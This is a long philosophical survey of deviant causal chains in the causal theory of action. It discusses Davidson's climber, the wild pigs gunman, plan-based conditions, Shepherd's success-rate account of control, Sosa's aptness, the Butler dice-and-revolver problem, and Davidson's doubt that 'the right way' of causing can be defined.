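The gunman who stampedes the pigs passes every test that the climber fails. He keeps his nerve, he guides his finger as it moves, and if he had intended to fire a second later, he would have done so. But the causal chain goes wrong after he moves his finger, so no condition on intentions and movements can explain why the killing was unintentional.

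Examining the later events doesn't explain it either. Keil compares deviance with the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. Nothing about a frightened herd is physically abnormal. Suppose a second gunman fires because he knows the shot will send the pigs through the gap where his enemy is standing. The noise, the stampede and the death could be exactly the same, but this man seems to have killed his enemy intentionally, and the obvious difference is that he planned for it to happen that way.

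Keil thinks this kind of deviance is a harder problem than basic deviance, though Davidson and many others thought the opposite. A physiologist might at least find something wrong with how the climber's brain controlled his muscles, whereas nothing malfunctions in the gunman or the pigs.

### From means to plans

In 1968, Jerome Shaffer answered Chisholm's case of the nephew with a condition about means. Shaffer held that when someone has to use a means to reach an end, they bring about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. The nephew killed his uncle by running him over, but he did not run him over intentionally. Shaffer therefore concluded, in words that Keil quotes, that "the purported counterexample fails". The case of the pigs also fails to meet the condition, because the gunman did not start the stampede intentionally.

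Shaffer's condition uses the word "intentionally" to explain when someone does something intentionally, but it is not viciously circular. We apply it to the end, then to the means, then to whatever the agent did to produce the means, until we reach something the agent does without any means, such as bending a finger. Formal definitions of intention contain versions of the same idea.

It is hard to decide what counts as the means. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, describes Robyn, who wants her cat off the windowsill and waves a hand in its face. Before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the frightened cat leaps from the sill. Robyn intentionally waved, which was her means, but she did not intentionally move the cat. The condition would exclude her case if everything between the wave and the leap, including the falling fan,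 counted as part of the means, but it would then exclude far too many other cases. A man who flips a switch to turn on a light also sends a current through wires he may know nothing about. He turns on the light intentionally, even though he does not send the current intentionally. He seems to need to be right only about the part of the chain he was counting on.

That suggests looking at the agent's plan. Keil points out that taking the right steps is not enough, because the agent also relies on those steps to have their expected effects. When something unforeseen interferes, the agent may fail, or may notice in time and adapt, as the gunman would if he saw the pigs break cover and drove them towards his victim. Deviance, in which the agent is what Keil calls "nature's handyman", arises only when the desired result comes about anyway, without the agent having fitted the new event into the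 plan.

### Following the plan

Myles Brand made plans central to his treatment of consequential deviance. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, explains that for Brand, an intention contains a plan that scripts the action, and an action that departs from the script is not intentional. In Adams's example, someone shoots at a burglar and misses widely, but the bullet glances off a brass lamp post and hits the burglar. On Brand's view, the shooter does not hit the burglar intentionally, because the script did not include the lamp post.

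Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published the most detailed condition of this kind in 1994. Di Nucci quotes it in full. In plainer words, an agent intentionally performs an action A at a certain time if, and only if:

1. the agent does A at that time, and doing it is an action;
2. in doing A, the agent suitably follows, and so has suitable guidance from, a plan that belongs to one of the agent's intentions;
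3. either (a) the agent's evidence at the time, on balance, strongly favours the view that a certain process makes up at least part of doing A, and that process is not significantly different from the actual one; or (b) the agent displays a suitably reliable skill in doing A in this way; and
4. the route that the agent follows in carrying out the plan is, in the circumstances, a means from which one could suitably predict success, and this reliability depends appropriately on the agent's having suitably reliable control over whether he or she succeeds when aiming at A.

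Clauses 3(b) and 4 mainly concern skill and luck. It is mostly clauses 2 and 3(a) that rule out the pig case as an intentional killing. The gunman planned for a bullet to hit the man, and he did not follow that plan all the way to the death. His evidence also pointed to a killing by gunshot, but the actual killing happened very differently.

Clause 3(a) mentions both the plan and the evidence because an action can fit the agent's plan but conflict with her evidence. In another of Mele and Moser's examples, Ann works at a concert hall, where she gives men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right, without looking at the slips. One of the slips in her left pocket is white litmus paper, which turns blue when Harry touches it. Ann has followed her plan to give Harry a blue slip from her left pocket, but her evidence strongly suggested that the slip was already blue, so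 clause 3(a) fails. The clause covers assumptions too ordinary for the agent to have made them part of the plan.

Theorists who explain actions by goals instead of causes also need something like these clauses. Barry takes George Wilson and Carl Ginet to hold, roughly, that we can explain someone's movement by a goal if the person intended that very movement to achieve it. Barry's counterexample is Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball up wildly, intending that very throw to score. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that starts a fan, and the fan blows the ball into the hoop. Andy had the required intention about his throw and the ball went in, but he did not score intentionally.

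Di Nucci thinks the appeal to plans changes the example instead of explaining it. If a gunman simply intends to shoot someone dead, he argues, we can't add that he intends to do it by a hit to the chest, because that intention is harder to fulfil. But the intention to shoot him dead already seems to exclude the pigs, since they trampled the man and no bullet hit him. Di Nucci himself doubts that the gunman shot his victim dead. His objection would be good if excluding the pigs required the extra detail.

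He also argues that adding detail leads to a regress. Suppose the bullet does hit the victim in the chest, but she is wearing a bullet-proof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife that kills her. The killer can say he meant the bullet itself to kill her. If we add this to his plan, somebody can invent another case, and eventually the plan will contain more than anyone has in mind when pulling a trigger. I don't think the knife case requires any new detail, because people who shoot to kill normally expect the bullet wound to kill. Still, it is hard to see how any list of details could anticipate every strange route from the shot to the death.

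Even a perfect match with the plan may not be enough. In Di Nucci's last example, Ian plans to put a bullet through Jen's forehead, and it goes exactly where he planned, but only because an invisible superhero took hold of it halfway and guided it there. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen at all. If plan-matching means only that the planned events occur, this is a counterexample. It less clearly refutes the full definition, because Ian's evidence gave him no reason to expect a superhero, and clause 4 requires him to have control. Di Nucci would reply that a causal theorist who relies on clause 4 has conceded his main point, that control, not the match with the plan, makes the difference.

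### How close is close enough

Keil's objection is about how closely events must match a plan, and ordinary cases are enough to raise it. Hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it. A bullet drifts a little, or the victim turns his head. If every mismatch made a result unintentional, people would achieve hardly anything intentionally. Mele and Moser therefore exclude only *significant* differences, which leaves the question of what makes a difference significant.

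Plans also leave most things open, and an event cannot conflict with a plan that includes nothing about such events. Keil, borrowing from literary theory, compares the gaps in a plan to those in a novel. Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter, whereas every real person either has one or does not. When someone carries out a plan, actual events settle the details it left open. The gunman did not notice the pigs, so he could hardly have planned to kill his victim without their help.

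Keil seems to overstate this in the case of the pigs, since the gunman surely planned for the bullet to hit the man, and it did not. Keil does discuss a gunman who announces that he will kill with a well-aimed shot to the head, and who has noticed the pigs but thinks they are unlikely to interfere. Keil says that if the pigs then kill the victim, this gunman's intention has simply failed, so the case is no longer deviant. But the gunman wanted the man dead, and his shot led to the man's death. It is more natural to say that he reached his goal although his plan failed, and plan-matching needs this distinction between goal and plan.

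The objection has more force when the unplanned event is small. Keil imagines a man who dies of a shot to the head. Many years later, it turns out that the bullet had bounced off a rock. The gunman probably had no thoughts about rocks. Ginet describes a footballer who kicks the ball hard towards the goal, intending to score. The goalkeeper deflects it slightly, but not nearly enough to keep it out. Ginet says that the player still scored intentionally, and Keil agrees.

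One difference between the goalkeeper and lamp post cases is that the ball was going in anyway, whereas the bullet would have missed the burglar. But whether the result would have happened anyway cannot be the whole test. If the pigs trample a man to death just before a well-aimed bullet would have killed him, the gunman did not kill him intentionally. It seems to matter whether the step the agent was relying on still produces the result. The player's kick carries the ball into the goal despite the goalkeeper's touch, whereas the pigs kill the man before the bullet can. This gives plan-matching a rough standard, though cases such as the rock remain borderline. Criminal courts face a similar question of degree when they ask whether a death was too remote from what the defendant did.

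Christoph Lumer proposed a different test, which Keil adopts: would the agent have acted the same way if he had known about the complication beforehand? The footballer would still have kicked the ball as he did, so he scored intentionally. But the answer depends on how much we imagine the agent knowing. If the gunman had known only that his shot would miss and frighten some pigs, he would have aimed more carefully. If he had also known that the pigs would kill his victim, he might have fired the same way. The second version of the test would count the killing as intentional, so Lumer has to explain why we should prefer the first.

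Keil himself argues that we can say only afterwards what a deviant chain deviates from. Before acting, the gunman could rule out complications only in a general way, by assuming that everything would go normally. Once he knows about the pigs, he can say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." According to Keil, he is then making his earlier intention more specific, not changing it. The gunman's state of mind when he fired already determined what he would have said if someone who could foresee the pigs had asked him about them, so his later answer is not arbitrary. A chain can also be deviant even if nobody ever discovers the deviance, for example when a shot bounces off a rock.

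This explains why the gunman's protest is more than an afterthought, but it makes a lot depend on his reaction, and a different gunman might be pleased that the pigs killed his victim.

### Intending a result by any route

To test the idea that an agent might accept any route to the result, Keil considers a woman who is determined to die and combines four methods. She takes an overdose of sleeping pills, then stands on a bridge over a river with a rope round her neck and a pistol at her head. When she jumps, the pistol goes off and severs the rope, and she falls into icy water. She narrowly escapes drowning and vomits up the pills, but three days later she dies of pneumonia.

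Keil first answers "Yes and no" to whether she achieved her aim. She did if she intended to die no matter how, but not if she intended to die in one of the four ways. Her precautions suggest that she cared much more about dying than about the method, and one can imagine her saying "So be it" about the pneumonia. Keil considers calling such intentions "stoic". Someone with a stoic intention would aim at a result but accept any event that helped to bring it about, and would therefore be immune to deviance.

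He concludes that there are probably no such intentions. The pneumonia was unforeseen, so it could not have been part of what she intended. Accepting it afterwards cannot change that, because on a causal theory only the attitudes she had before acting can have caused what she did. And if people could intend a result by any route at all, we would lose the distinction between what they do and what happens to them.

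The first of these reasons is weak, because people can intend unforeseen things under a general description, as when someone decides to take whichever train comes first. The last reason is better. Most killers presumably do not much mind whether their victim dies from a bullet or under a herd of pigs, so if not minding were enough, the wild pigs example would not be a problem. A plan has to contain some idea of how the action will lead to the result, so someone can be indifferent between routes without having a plan that includes them all.

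The woman's case is harder because her plan included several routes. If she had drowned, we would naturally say that she killed herself intentionally, even though she did not expect to reach the water by shooting through the rope. Dying of pneumonia after falling into icy water is not very different from drowning in it. I think Keil's "yes and no" is about right, and the case is a problem only for someone who expects a sharp boundary.

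But it creates a difficulty for Keil's own proposal. He accepts the gunman's "I didn't mean to do it like that" as evidence about the earlier intention, but dismisses the woman's "So be it" as a rationalisation. He could reply that hindsight may narrow an intention but never widen it. That is reasonable, but we still have to know how wide the intention was to begin with.

### Acting on the wrong person or thing

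In mistaken-identity deviance, the process from the intention to the result can be entirely normal. Suppose that Chisholm's nephew plans to kill his uncle once the uncle has signed a new will. While driving calmly, he sees a man in the road, mistakes him for a business rival whom he also wants dead, drives straight at him and kills him. The nephew intentionally killed the man in the road, who was in fact his uncle, but he did not intentionally kill his uncle.

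Shaffer's condition does not clearly exclude this case. The nephew's means was to run the man over, and this time he did so intentionally. One could insist that the means was running over *his uncle*, which he did not do intentionally, but whether he did that intentionally is very close to what the condition was supposed to explain. So Shaffer's reply to Chisholm worked mainly because the original nephew had lost control of the car.

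We can therefore separate the two faults in the original case, loss of control and mistaken identity. If the nephew recognises his uncle in the road, and the sight unnerves him so much that he loses control and hits him, only the loss of control remains, and he is in much the same position as the climber. The calm nephew has control but is wrong about who is in front of him. Either fault makes the killing of the uncle unintentional, and without either, the case is an ordinary murder.

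Mele introduced the term "tertiary waywardness" for a somewhat broader kind of case. *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (Mele 1987) describes Fred, who is taking a multiple-choice test. He circles his answers on the question sheet before copying them onto the answer sheet. He is confident that the answer to question 45 is "bee", which is printed next to the letter "a", but he circles "b" by a slip of the pencil. The correct answer happens to be "b". Later he sees the circled "b" and fills in the space under "b", intending to give the right answer. He gives the right answer, but not intentionally.

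Mele used Fred's case against Brand, who held that an action is intentional if the agent has a plan that includes it and follows the plan in performing it. When Fred turns to the answer sheet, his plan is to give the correct answer by filling in the space under "b", and he does so. He would have failed to follow a longer plan that included copying the letter next to his chosen word, but he need not have had that plan in mind at that moment. The fault came before he formed the intention on which he acted, so we cannot find it by looking only at what happened afterwards. Clause 4 of Mele and Moser's later definition probably excludes Fred's case, since copying a letter that one has circled by accident is not a reliable way to get the answer right.

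Adams replied that Fred's false belief is not the real problem. Like Bishop, he relies on feedback. He holds that people do something intentionally when they intend to do it and the movements that produce the result depend on feedback about how those movements compare with the intention. Immobilising someone's arm, blindfolding them, or giving them false information that the goal has been reached can break this feedback loop. Fred's slip broke it in the third way. He meant to circle the letter next to "bee", did not, and processed what he saw as if he had. Adams concludes that Fred lost control at that point.

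This is a good diagnosis of Fred and of the calm nephew, who guides his movements by his intention to kill his rival, not his intention to kill his uncle. But it doesn't help with the pigs. The gunman intends to kill his victim, he monitors and corrects his movements until he has pulled the trigger, and those movements lead to the death, so he meets Adams's conditions. Adams says he can adapt the model to other kinds of deviance, but to deal with the pigs he would have to add something about what happens after the agent has finished moving, and a plan is the obvious candidate.

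### Causes that are too specific

On all these proposals, the agent's intention caused the result, but something else was missing. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, questions whether the intention caused the result at all. The argument relies on Stephen Yablo's 1992 proposal that a cause must be proportional to its effect, which means that the cause must be described in a way that is specific enough for the effect, but no more specific than necessary.

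Yablo's example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. The proportional cause of the peck is that the triangle was red. It would be misleading to say that she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, or because it was coloured, since she would not have pecked at a blue one. A second pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things, so for her the proportional cause is that the triangle was scarlet.

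McDonnell applies this to the climber. The climber loosened his hold because he was nervous, and he was nervous because he thought of deliberately harming someone. Any thought of that kind would have unnerved him, since ropes, weights and grips are not frightening in themselves. The proportional cause of his nervousness is therefore this general thought, not the more specific want and belief that Davidson gave him and that the causal theory's critic cites. The general thought lacks the detail about loosening a hold that made his attitudes match what happened. The match was therefore a fluke, and the critic no longer has a case in which matching attitudes cause the movement.

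McDonnell doesn't discuss the wild pigs, but the argument extends to them fairly well. A loud bang startled the herd. A shot into the air would have been enough, so shooting *at the victim* was more specific than the stampede required. The second gunman, who planned to use the pigs, needed only a loud bang and intended to make one. Proportionality may therefore help identify which parts of a plan have to match.

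McDonnell recognises that the proposal is most vulnerable on the question of what kind of constraint proportionality is. Drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, although many other poisons would have killed him too. If only proportional causes are real causes, much of what people ordinarily say about causes is false. If proportionality only makes a causal statement more informative, then the climber's specific attitudes did cause him to loosen his hold, and the counterexample still stands. McDonnell suggests that causal theorists can avoid this choice by adding a clause requiring the causal connections in their theories to be proportional.

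That argument seems hasty, because successful actions are often disproportionate in the same way. A poisoner who chooses hemlock and carries out her plan perfectly has killed intentionally, even though arsenic would have worked. A defender could describe her action more generally, as giving her victim a deadly poison. But if we may redescribe her action until it is proportional, we may also redescribe the climber's case. The thought of harming his companion unnerved him, and he did harm his companion, so the general descriptions match. McDonnell could answer that anything else that made him as nervous would also have loosened his grip, so even the thought of harm is too specific.

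This answer depends on the climber being easily frightened. Suppose instead that he is as particular as Alice, and only the thought of loosening his own hold on a rope can unnerve him. Then that specific thought is exactly what his nervousness required, and his nervousness is exactly what loosened his grip. Every link in the chain is proportional, but he still did not let go intentionally.

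## When the plan works but only by luck

An agent can bring about a result just as planned and still not seem to have done so intentionally. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes Frankie, a baseball player who usually misses the ball and has never hit a home run. When his coach rests the ball on a stand during practice, Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. But he has just seen a film that convinced him he only needs to believe in himself. So he shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and does exactly that, with the ball landing just beyond the fence.

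Frankie swings because he means to, nothing freakish happens to the ball in the air, and he isn't mistaken about what he is hitting. His plan is crude, but events follow it to the end. Shepherd nevertheless compares the swing with a case of Mele's, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. In both cases something happened to be in the right place at the right time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Frankie could have chosen not to swing. Shepherd does allow that Frankie had some small degree of control over the swing, but he lacked control over where the ball would go.

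### Control as a success rate

Frankie had the power to hit a home run off that pitch, since he did it. Shepherd calls this causal potency and distinguishes it from control, which requires being able to repeat the success under somewhat different conditions. To find out how much control Frankie had, we keep his intention fixed and vary the circumstances. The pitch might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be slightly more tired. If he would hit a home run in very few of these cases, he had little control over hitting one.

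The definition needs an intention, a level of closeness between the agent's behaviour and the content of that intention, and a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out. Then:

*degree of control at that level = circumstances in which the agent gets at least that close ÷ all circumstances in the set*

Suppose Bill tries to hit the bullseye on a dartboard in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control at the level of a perfect match is 0.11. He lands within one inch of the bullseye 46 times (including the 11 hits) and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control at those looser levels are 0.46 and 0.82. Shepherd doesn't think any single number sums up Bill's "total" control. Another player could land within five inches as often as Bill but hardly ever hit the bullseye.

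An attempt that succeeds can match the agent's intention less closely than one that fails. Becky, a basketball player, intends to put the ball through the hoop without touching the rim or the backboard. One of her shots smacks the back of the rim, takes an odd bounce, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. Another comes closer to the clean shot she intended but rolls out. Shepherd resists the conclusion that she exercised more control in the first because she scored, since that shot went in only because of the bounce. This seems right, and it means that we can't tell how much control someone exercised just from whether they succeeded.

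The choice of circumstances determines what the rate measures. To measure *narrow* control, we keep everything outside the agent the same and vary the agent's attention, tiredness and so on. To measure *wide* control, we vary the surroundings too. An amateur who throws well at his own pub with his own darts may have a fair amount of narrow control there but much less wide control. Shepherd also separates "hot" circumstances, in which fear or temptation works against the intention, from "cold" ones. A basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws may do far worse when the game is at stake and a crowd is screaming, however much he wants to score.

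### Using control to define the right kind of causing

It would be natural to say next that people exercise control to the extent that their behaviour matches their intention and the intention caused it non-deviantly. Shepherd considers this and rejects it as it stands, because someone who wants to know what non-deviant causation is will learn only that it is causation with control. But the success rate mentions neither deviance nor action, so Shepherd uses it to define non-deviant causation. Behaviour in a particular circumstance is non-deviantly caused if, and only if:

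1. it comes as close to the content of the intention as is normal for this agent, across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances that includes the actual one; and
2. the causal pathways that produced it are the ones normally responsible when this agent gets that close.

"Normal" is meant statistically here. Frankie's home run fails the first condition. A good golfer whose ball bounces off a tree into the middle of the fairway meets the first condition, because she often reaches the fairway. She fails the second because she doesn't usually get there by hitting trees. Shepherd holds that the climber and the gunman with the pigs fail as well, since nobody who relied on failing nerves or passing pigs would succeed very often. A person can meet both conditions on a first attempt, because the other circumstances are hypothetical. For intentional action, Shepherd also requires the match to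 be close enough for the activity in question, and accepts that the boundary is vague.

The definition has an odd consequence for people who succeed only some of the time. Suppose Dwight, who makes half of his free throws, makes one and misses the next, with no relevant difference between the causal pathways. Shepherd concludes that the difference between the two shots is noise, and that Dwight exercised no more control when he scored than when he missed. This is not much of a problem for a player who scores half the time. But suppose someone succeeds only four times in a hundred, by the same pathway that leads to the ninety-six failures. The first condition seems to make each of those four successes deviant, although nothing in the causal chain went wrong.

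Shepherd later revised the second condition to require that the pathways lead to success often enough when the agent takes them. Shepherd also came to hold that if nothing relevant separates the four successes from the failures, all of them are non-deviant, and the successes owe something to luck. This is hard to reconcile with "often enough", unless four times in a hundred is enough, but it is still the better description of the case. On the revised view, a lucky success can fall short of intentional action even if it is non-deviant, because the agent also needs a good plan, meaning one that reliably produces an action of the relevant kind when the agent follows it. Frankie's plan of shutting his eyes and swinging hard is not a good plan for hitting home runs.

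### Which circumstances count

All of this depends on choosing the set of circumstances well. Shepherd says a set is well chosen if it yields "an interesting measure" of the agent's control, is large enough to give stable statistics, and treats the agent's own powers in some principled way. A coach comparing two dart players can reasonably pick whichever set answers the coach's question, but whether Bill hit the bullseye intentionally last night shouldn't depend on what anybody finds interesting.

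The choice of which circumstances to compare can change whether a success counts as deviant. In an example from Shepherd's later work, a man is anxious but well rested. He usually does badly when he is this anxious and usually does well when he is this rested. If he now succeeds in a way that is unusual for someone so anxious but ordinary for someone so rested, his success counts as deviant when compared with the anxious cases but not when compared with the rested ones. Shepherd proposes starting from the actual situation, including everything about it that makes a difference, both the anxiety and the rest, and then varying the details in the ways they were likely to vary.

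That settles the anxious man's case, but one still has to decide how finely to sort the pathways. "Swinging hard with his eyes shut" almost never gives Frankie a home run, but "swinging along precisely this arc at a ball in precisely this place" does every time. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It also affects theories on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, since any particular process belongs to many types, some reliable and some not.

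It is sensible to prefer the broader description of what Frankie did, because with his eyes shut he couldn't fit his swing to the path of the ball and would probably have missed if he had tried again. The description should therefore include only what his way of trying would hold steady from one attempt to the next. But this reasoning already relies on a view about what Frankie could guide, so the problem of saying what control is remains, though it is smaller. No reasonable choice of circumstances gives Frankie much control over home runs, and the disagreements will mostly concern people in the middle, like Bill.

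A more serious difficulty is that deviance can be reliable. Suppose that the thought of dropping anyone always unnerves Davidson's climber so much that his hands open. He intends simply to let go. His behaviour then matches his intention in every circumstance, and always by the same pathway, so he meets both conditions. Yet he still does not let go intentionally.

Shepherd considers a related case, in which the climber's grip is so loose that anything he does will release the rope. He replies that if the climber planned to let go in a certain way, his behaviour probably didn't match the plan. If the climber planned only to let go, in no particular way, Shepherd accepts that the causation was not deviant. He defends this with the example of an angel balanced on the head of a pin. The angel intends only to fall, its intentions produce random movements, and any movement will make it fall. That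 verdict is perhaps acceptable for the angel, but it is much harder to accept for the nervous climber.

The sensitivity condition excludes the climber, because if he had intended to let go on a count of three, his hands would have opened too early. Shepherd has a reason not to combine Bishop's test, which varies the intention, with his own, which keeps it fixed. Someone might be able to carry out one plan very well in all sorts of conditions but be unable to carry out any slightly different plan, like a beginner who can play only one tune. Such a person still seems to have control. The beginner would meet a more modest requirement, such as being able to vary when one starts, but the climber would not.

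### Skill, dice and competence

Mele and Moser deal with luck in the clauses of their definition on reliable skill and reliable control. They count people as skilled at doing something in a certain way if, given the intention and a suitable situation, they have a propensity to do so that is greater than chance alone would provide. This easily excludes Frankie, but it also excludes some people who are almost certain to succeed.

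Mele and Moser credit one such case to Michael Costa. Mike wants to win twenty dollars, and he will if his next throw of two fair dice is anything other than a double six. He throws a seven. His chance of success was 35 in 36, far better than Bill's chance of hitting the bullseye, but Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally threw something other than a double six, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They describe his success as statistically reliable luck. Similarly, if someone buys a ticket in a fair lottery wanting to lose, and does lose, it would be strange to say that they lost intentionally, even though losing was the most likely result.

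Shepherd disagrees about Mike. A basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws can blame himself for some of his misses, because he was distracted or didn't take a breath. But even when he does everything he can, he still has some chance of missing. If we can't ask more of him than reliability, Shepherd sees no good reason to ask more of Mike. Shepherd admits that this is unintuitive.

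The comparison leaves out how much each outcome depends on the agent's intention. If the basketball player had wanted to miss, he would have missed nearly every time, but if Mike had wanted a double six, he would have thrown the dice the same way and still had a 35 in 36 chance of getting something else. A success rate measured with the intention held fixed cannot capture this difference, which is also why it worked poorly for the reliably nervous climber.

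One could require that agents be able to improve their chances of success. Joshua Gert argued against this in 2004, and Shepherd illustrates the objection with a device that has a 92 per cent chance of killing someone. The person who triggers it can't raise that figure, but if the victim dies, the killing is obviously intentional. That seems correct, because the killer's aim affected whether the victim was in danger at all. Mike could have refused to throw, but he wanted the throw to come out a particular way, and his aim had no effect on that.

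Ernest Sosa approaches luck through competence. He introduces his view with the example of an archer's shot, which is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it displays the archer's competence, and *apt* if its success displays that competence. One gust of wind might blow a good archer's arrow off course and another might blow it back. The shot is then accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not account for the hit. Sosa uses aptness to explain knowledge and perception as well as intentional action. On this approach, an intentional action carries out an intention in a way that displays the agent's competence.

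For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, across a wide enough variety of conditions. These include the agent's own condition, such as being awake and sober, and the surroundings. This is close to Shepherd's success rate, and "reliably enough" and "wide enough" leave similar questions open. Sosa's account also needs a way to exclude Mike, who succeeds very reliably when he tries. The obvious answer is that the disposition belongs to the dice and not to him, since anyone who threw them would have had the same chance, whatever they wanted.

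Sosa differs most from Shepherd on how the general ability bears on the particular success. Shepherd asks whether the success came about by the usual pathway, whereas Sosa asks whether it manifested the ability, as one might ask whether a glass broke because it was fragile or because somebody took a hammer to it. Sosa's test gives the right result about the gusts of wind, even in a place where gusts usually come in pairs that cancel out. But he then has to rely on "manifests" to exclude much of what Davidson excluded with "in the right way".

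### The long shot that kills

Suppose a novice shoots at a man so far away that he would miss ninety-nine times in a hundred. The novice wants to kill him and aims as carefully as he can. The bullet hits the man exactly where the novice hoped, and he dies of the wound. Many people would say without hesitation that the novice killed him intentionally.

None of the three accounts readily supports this intuition. The novice's success rate is 0.01, he has no reliable skill at this distance, and his shot is accurate but not adroit. Part of the gap may come from how the case is described. A bullseye is small, but a shot can kill by hitting a man in many places, so the same novice might have more control over killing than over hitting a bullseye. But the intuition hardly changes if we move the victim far enough away to make the chances equal.

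Gilbert Harman supported this intuition in 1976, in a discussion of a sniper who shoots at a distant soldier with little chance of hitting him. A year later, Ronald Butler posed a problem to readers of the journal *Analysis* that removes skill from the comparison. Brown hopes to throw a six in an ordinary game of dice, and does. We would not say that he threw it intentionally. Brown then puts one live round into a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. His chance of success is again one in six, but if Smith dies, we would say that Brown killed him intentionally.

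*The Butler problem revisited* explains that E. J. Lowe considered the two cases "formally quite parallel" and attributed our different reactions to the moral seriousness of killing. Leo Katz thought this explanation tempting but misguided. Butler himself dismissed it as "Nonsense!" because Brown could just as easily have shot a bottle intentionally with the same revolver and the same odds, and shooting a bottle is not a grave moral matter.

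Butler's reply is good if people share his judgment about the bottle. Some evidence suggests that they share it less fully than he supposed, since *Blame, Badness, and Intentional Action* (2004) reports that people more readily call a one-in-six shot intentional when it hits a person than when it hits a target. This shows that moral weight makes some difference to what people say, but not that it accounts for the whole difference between the revolver and the die.

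The two cases are also less parallel than Lowe thought. In an ordinary game, Brown throws the die when his turn comes, whatever he hopes for, and his hope doesn't affect which side lands face up. With the revolver, he fires at Smith only because he wants Smith dead. In a related proposal, Quillien explains people's judgments about luck by how strongly they think the agent's desire caused the outcome. Some of the contrast remains, because a man who picks up a die solely to throw a six, and gets one, still doesn't seem to have thrown the six intentionally.

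Luck also enters the gun and die cases at different points. Once the chamber has stopped with the live round in place, Brown can kill Smith nearly every time he pulls the trigger. He has a great deal of control if Shepherd's set of circumstances begins after the spin and keeps the chamber where it is, but he succeeds only one time in six if it begins before the spin. The die case has no comparable moment when Brown still has something to do and can do it reliably. A defender of the skill requirement could therefore accept that Brown killed Smith intentionally, by saying that he was lucky that the chamber stopped on the live round but had the skill to shoot Smith once it did.

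That defence doesn't work for the novice. He needs luck because his hands are unsteady, and he would be a poor shot in any fairly chosen surroundings. His desire did affect the outcome, because he wouldn't have fired without it and he pointed the rifle where he did because of it. But the same is true when he aims at a paper target and hits the bullseye. So whether his aim is enough for intentional action or his lack of skill rules it out, it seems that the killing and the bullseye should get the same verdict.

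Some philosophers are willing to apply the skill requirement strictly, and they similarly disagree with Davidson about the man making ten carbon copies. Shepherd and Carter (2022) note that Michael Thompson and Will Small, among others, suggest that the copier's success is too lucky to be intentional. The novice with the rifle is a better case for the strict view, because the copier may have more control than he thinks.

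Someone who denies that the novice killed the man intentionally can still blame him for intending the death, attempting to bring it about, and causing it by that attempt. They can explain the intuition that he killed intentionally as a reluctance to say anything that makes the death sound like an accident. This explanation is probably partly right. When a killer says he didn't do it intentionally, people take him to be denying that he meant to do it, and the novice certainly did mean to.

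But the same reluctance appears where there is nobody to blame. Suppose the novice shoots at a distant lamp to make it dark, and breaks it by a fluke. It would be natural to say that he broke the lamp intentionally, but less natural to say that he intentionally hit a bullseye with an equally lucky shot. A better explanation may be that hitting a bullseye is an achievement in a game of skill, unlike breaking a lamp or killing a man, and we are slow to credit unskilled people with such achievements. Shepherd remarks that the required closeness of match depends on the activity. If this explanation is right, the required success rate could also depend on the activity, and be high for games of skill and very low for breaking things.

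## Whether the right kind of causing can be defined at all

Every repair to the causal theory leaves some case unsettled, and philosophers are still looking for a better one. In 2025, *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* looked for a solution in the motor system, and Buckareff looked for one in the aims of whoever intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution and lists six authors who doubt that any solution exists.

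If the sceptics are right, one could conclude that the causal theory is false and that mental causes are not what makes behaviour intentional. One could instead conclude that the theory is true but cannot be turned into a reductive definition, which would explain what intentional action is without relying on notions such as action or control.

Davidson recalled in "Intending" that when he wrote his 1963 paper, he thought it possible to describe in non-circular terms "the right way" for reasons to cause an action. By 1973 he despaired of doing so. He still held that reasons cause actions, but no longer expected anyone to say in general how they must do it.

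### Davidson's argument from laws

Davidson's reason was that a complete list of conditions would amount to a law. If the list excluded the climber, the gunman and every similar case, we could say that whenever its conditions hold, "there always is an intentional action of a specified type". We would no longer need the word "cause", which Davidson thought we use when we lack detailed laws. "Unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance," he wrote. But he held that no strict laws link mental states to actions, so nobody could complete the list.

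An example from Jaegwon Kim helps show why such laws are hard to find. Löhrer (2006) discusses it in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, a review of the dispute between causal theorists and their rivals. Someone wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will provide it. We might expect her to open it, but she may dislike the street noise more than she wants the air. Or she may open it despite the noise because she thinks her sick mother needs the air. Any further detail about her reasons can change what we should expect her to do. Davidson thought this was unavoidable, because we can attribute a belief or desire to someone only as part of a pattern of attitudes that makes reasonable sense. He thought that any strict law we found would no longer be about beliefs and desires.

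Keil calls this position "defeatism" and defends it. He adds that too many things can interfere with a plan for anyone to list them all. The phrase "in the right way" expresses our unwillingness to accept deviant cases but does not help us exclude them.

Davidson's argument works well against a definition that tries to guarantee an action from the agent's attitudes alone, but it is weaker against one that also mentions how those attitudes led to the movement. Suppose sunlight passes through a lens and sets fire to a curtain, and the fire burns someone's arm. The sun caused the burn, but it isn't sunburn, because sunburn requires the radiation to damage the skin directly. We can say this without knowing any strict law about who will get sunburnt. Similarly, the sensitivity condition specifies how a movement must depend on an intention to count as an action, without predicting that the intention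 will produce the movement. Keil's point about endless complications doesn't settle the matter either, since missing a target is easy to define even though there are endless ways to do it.

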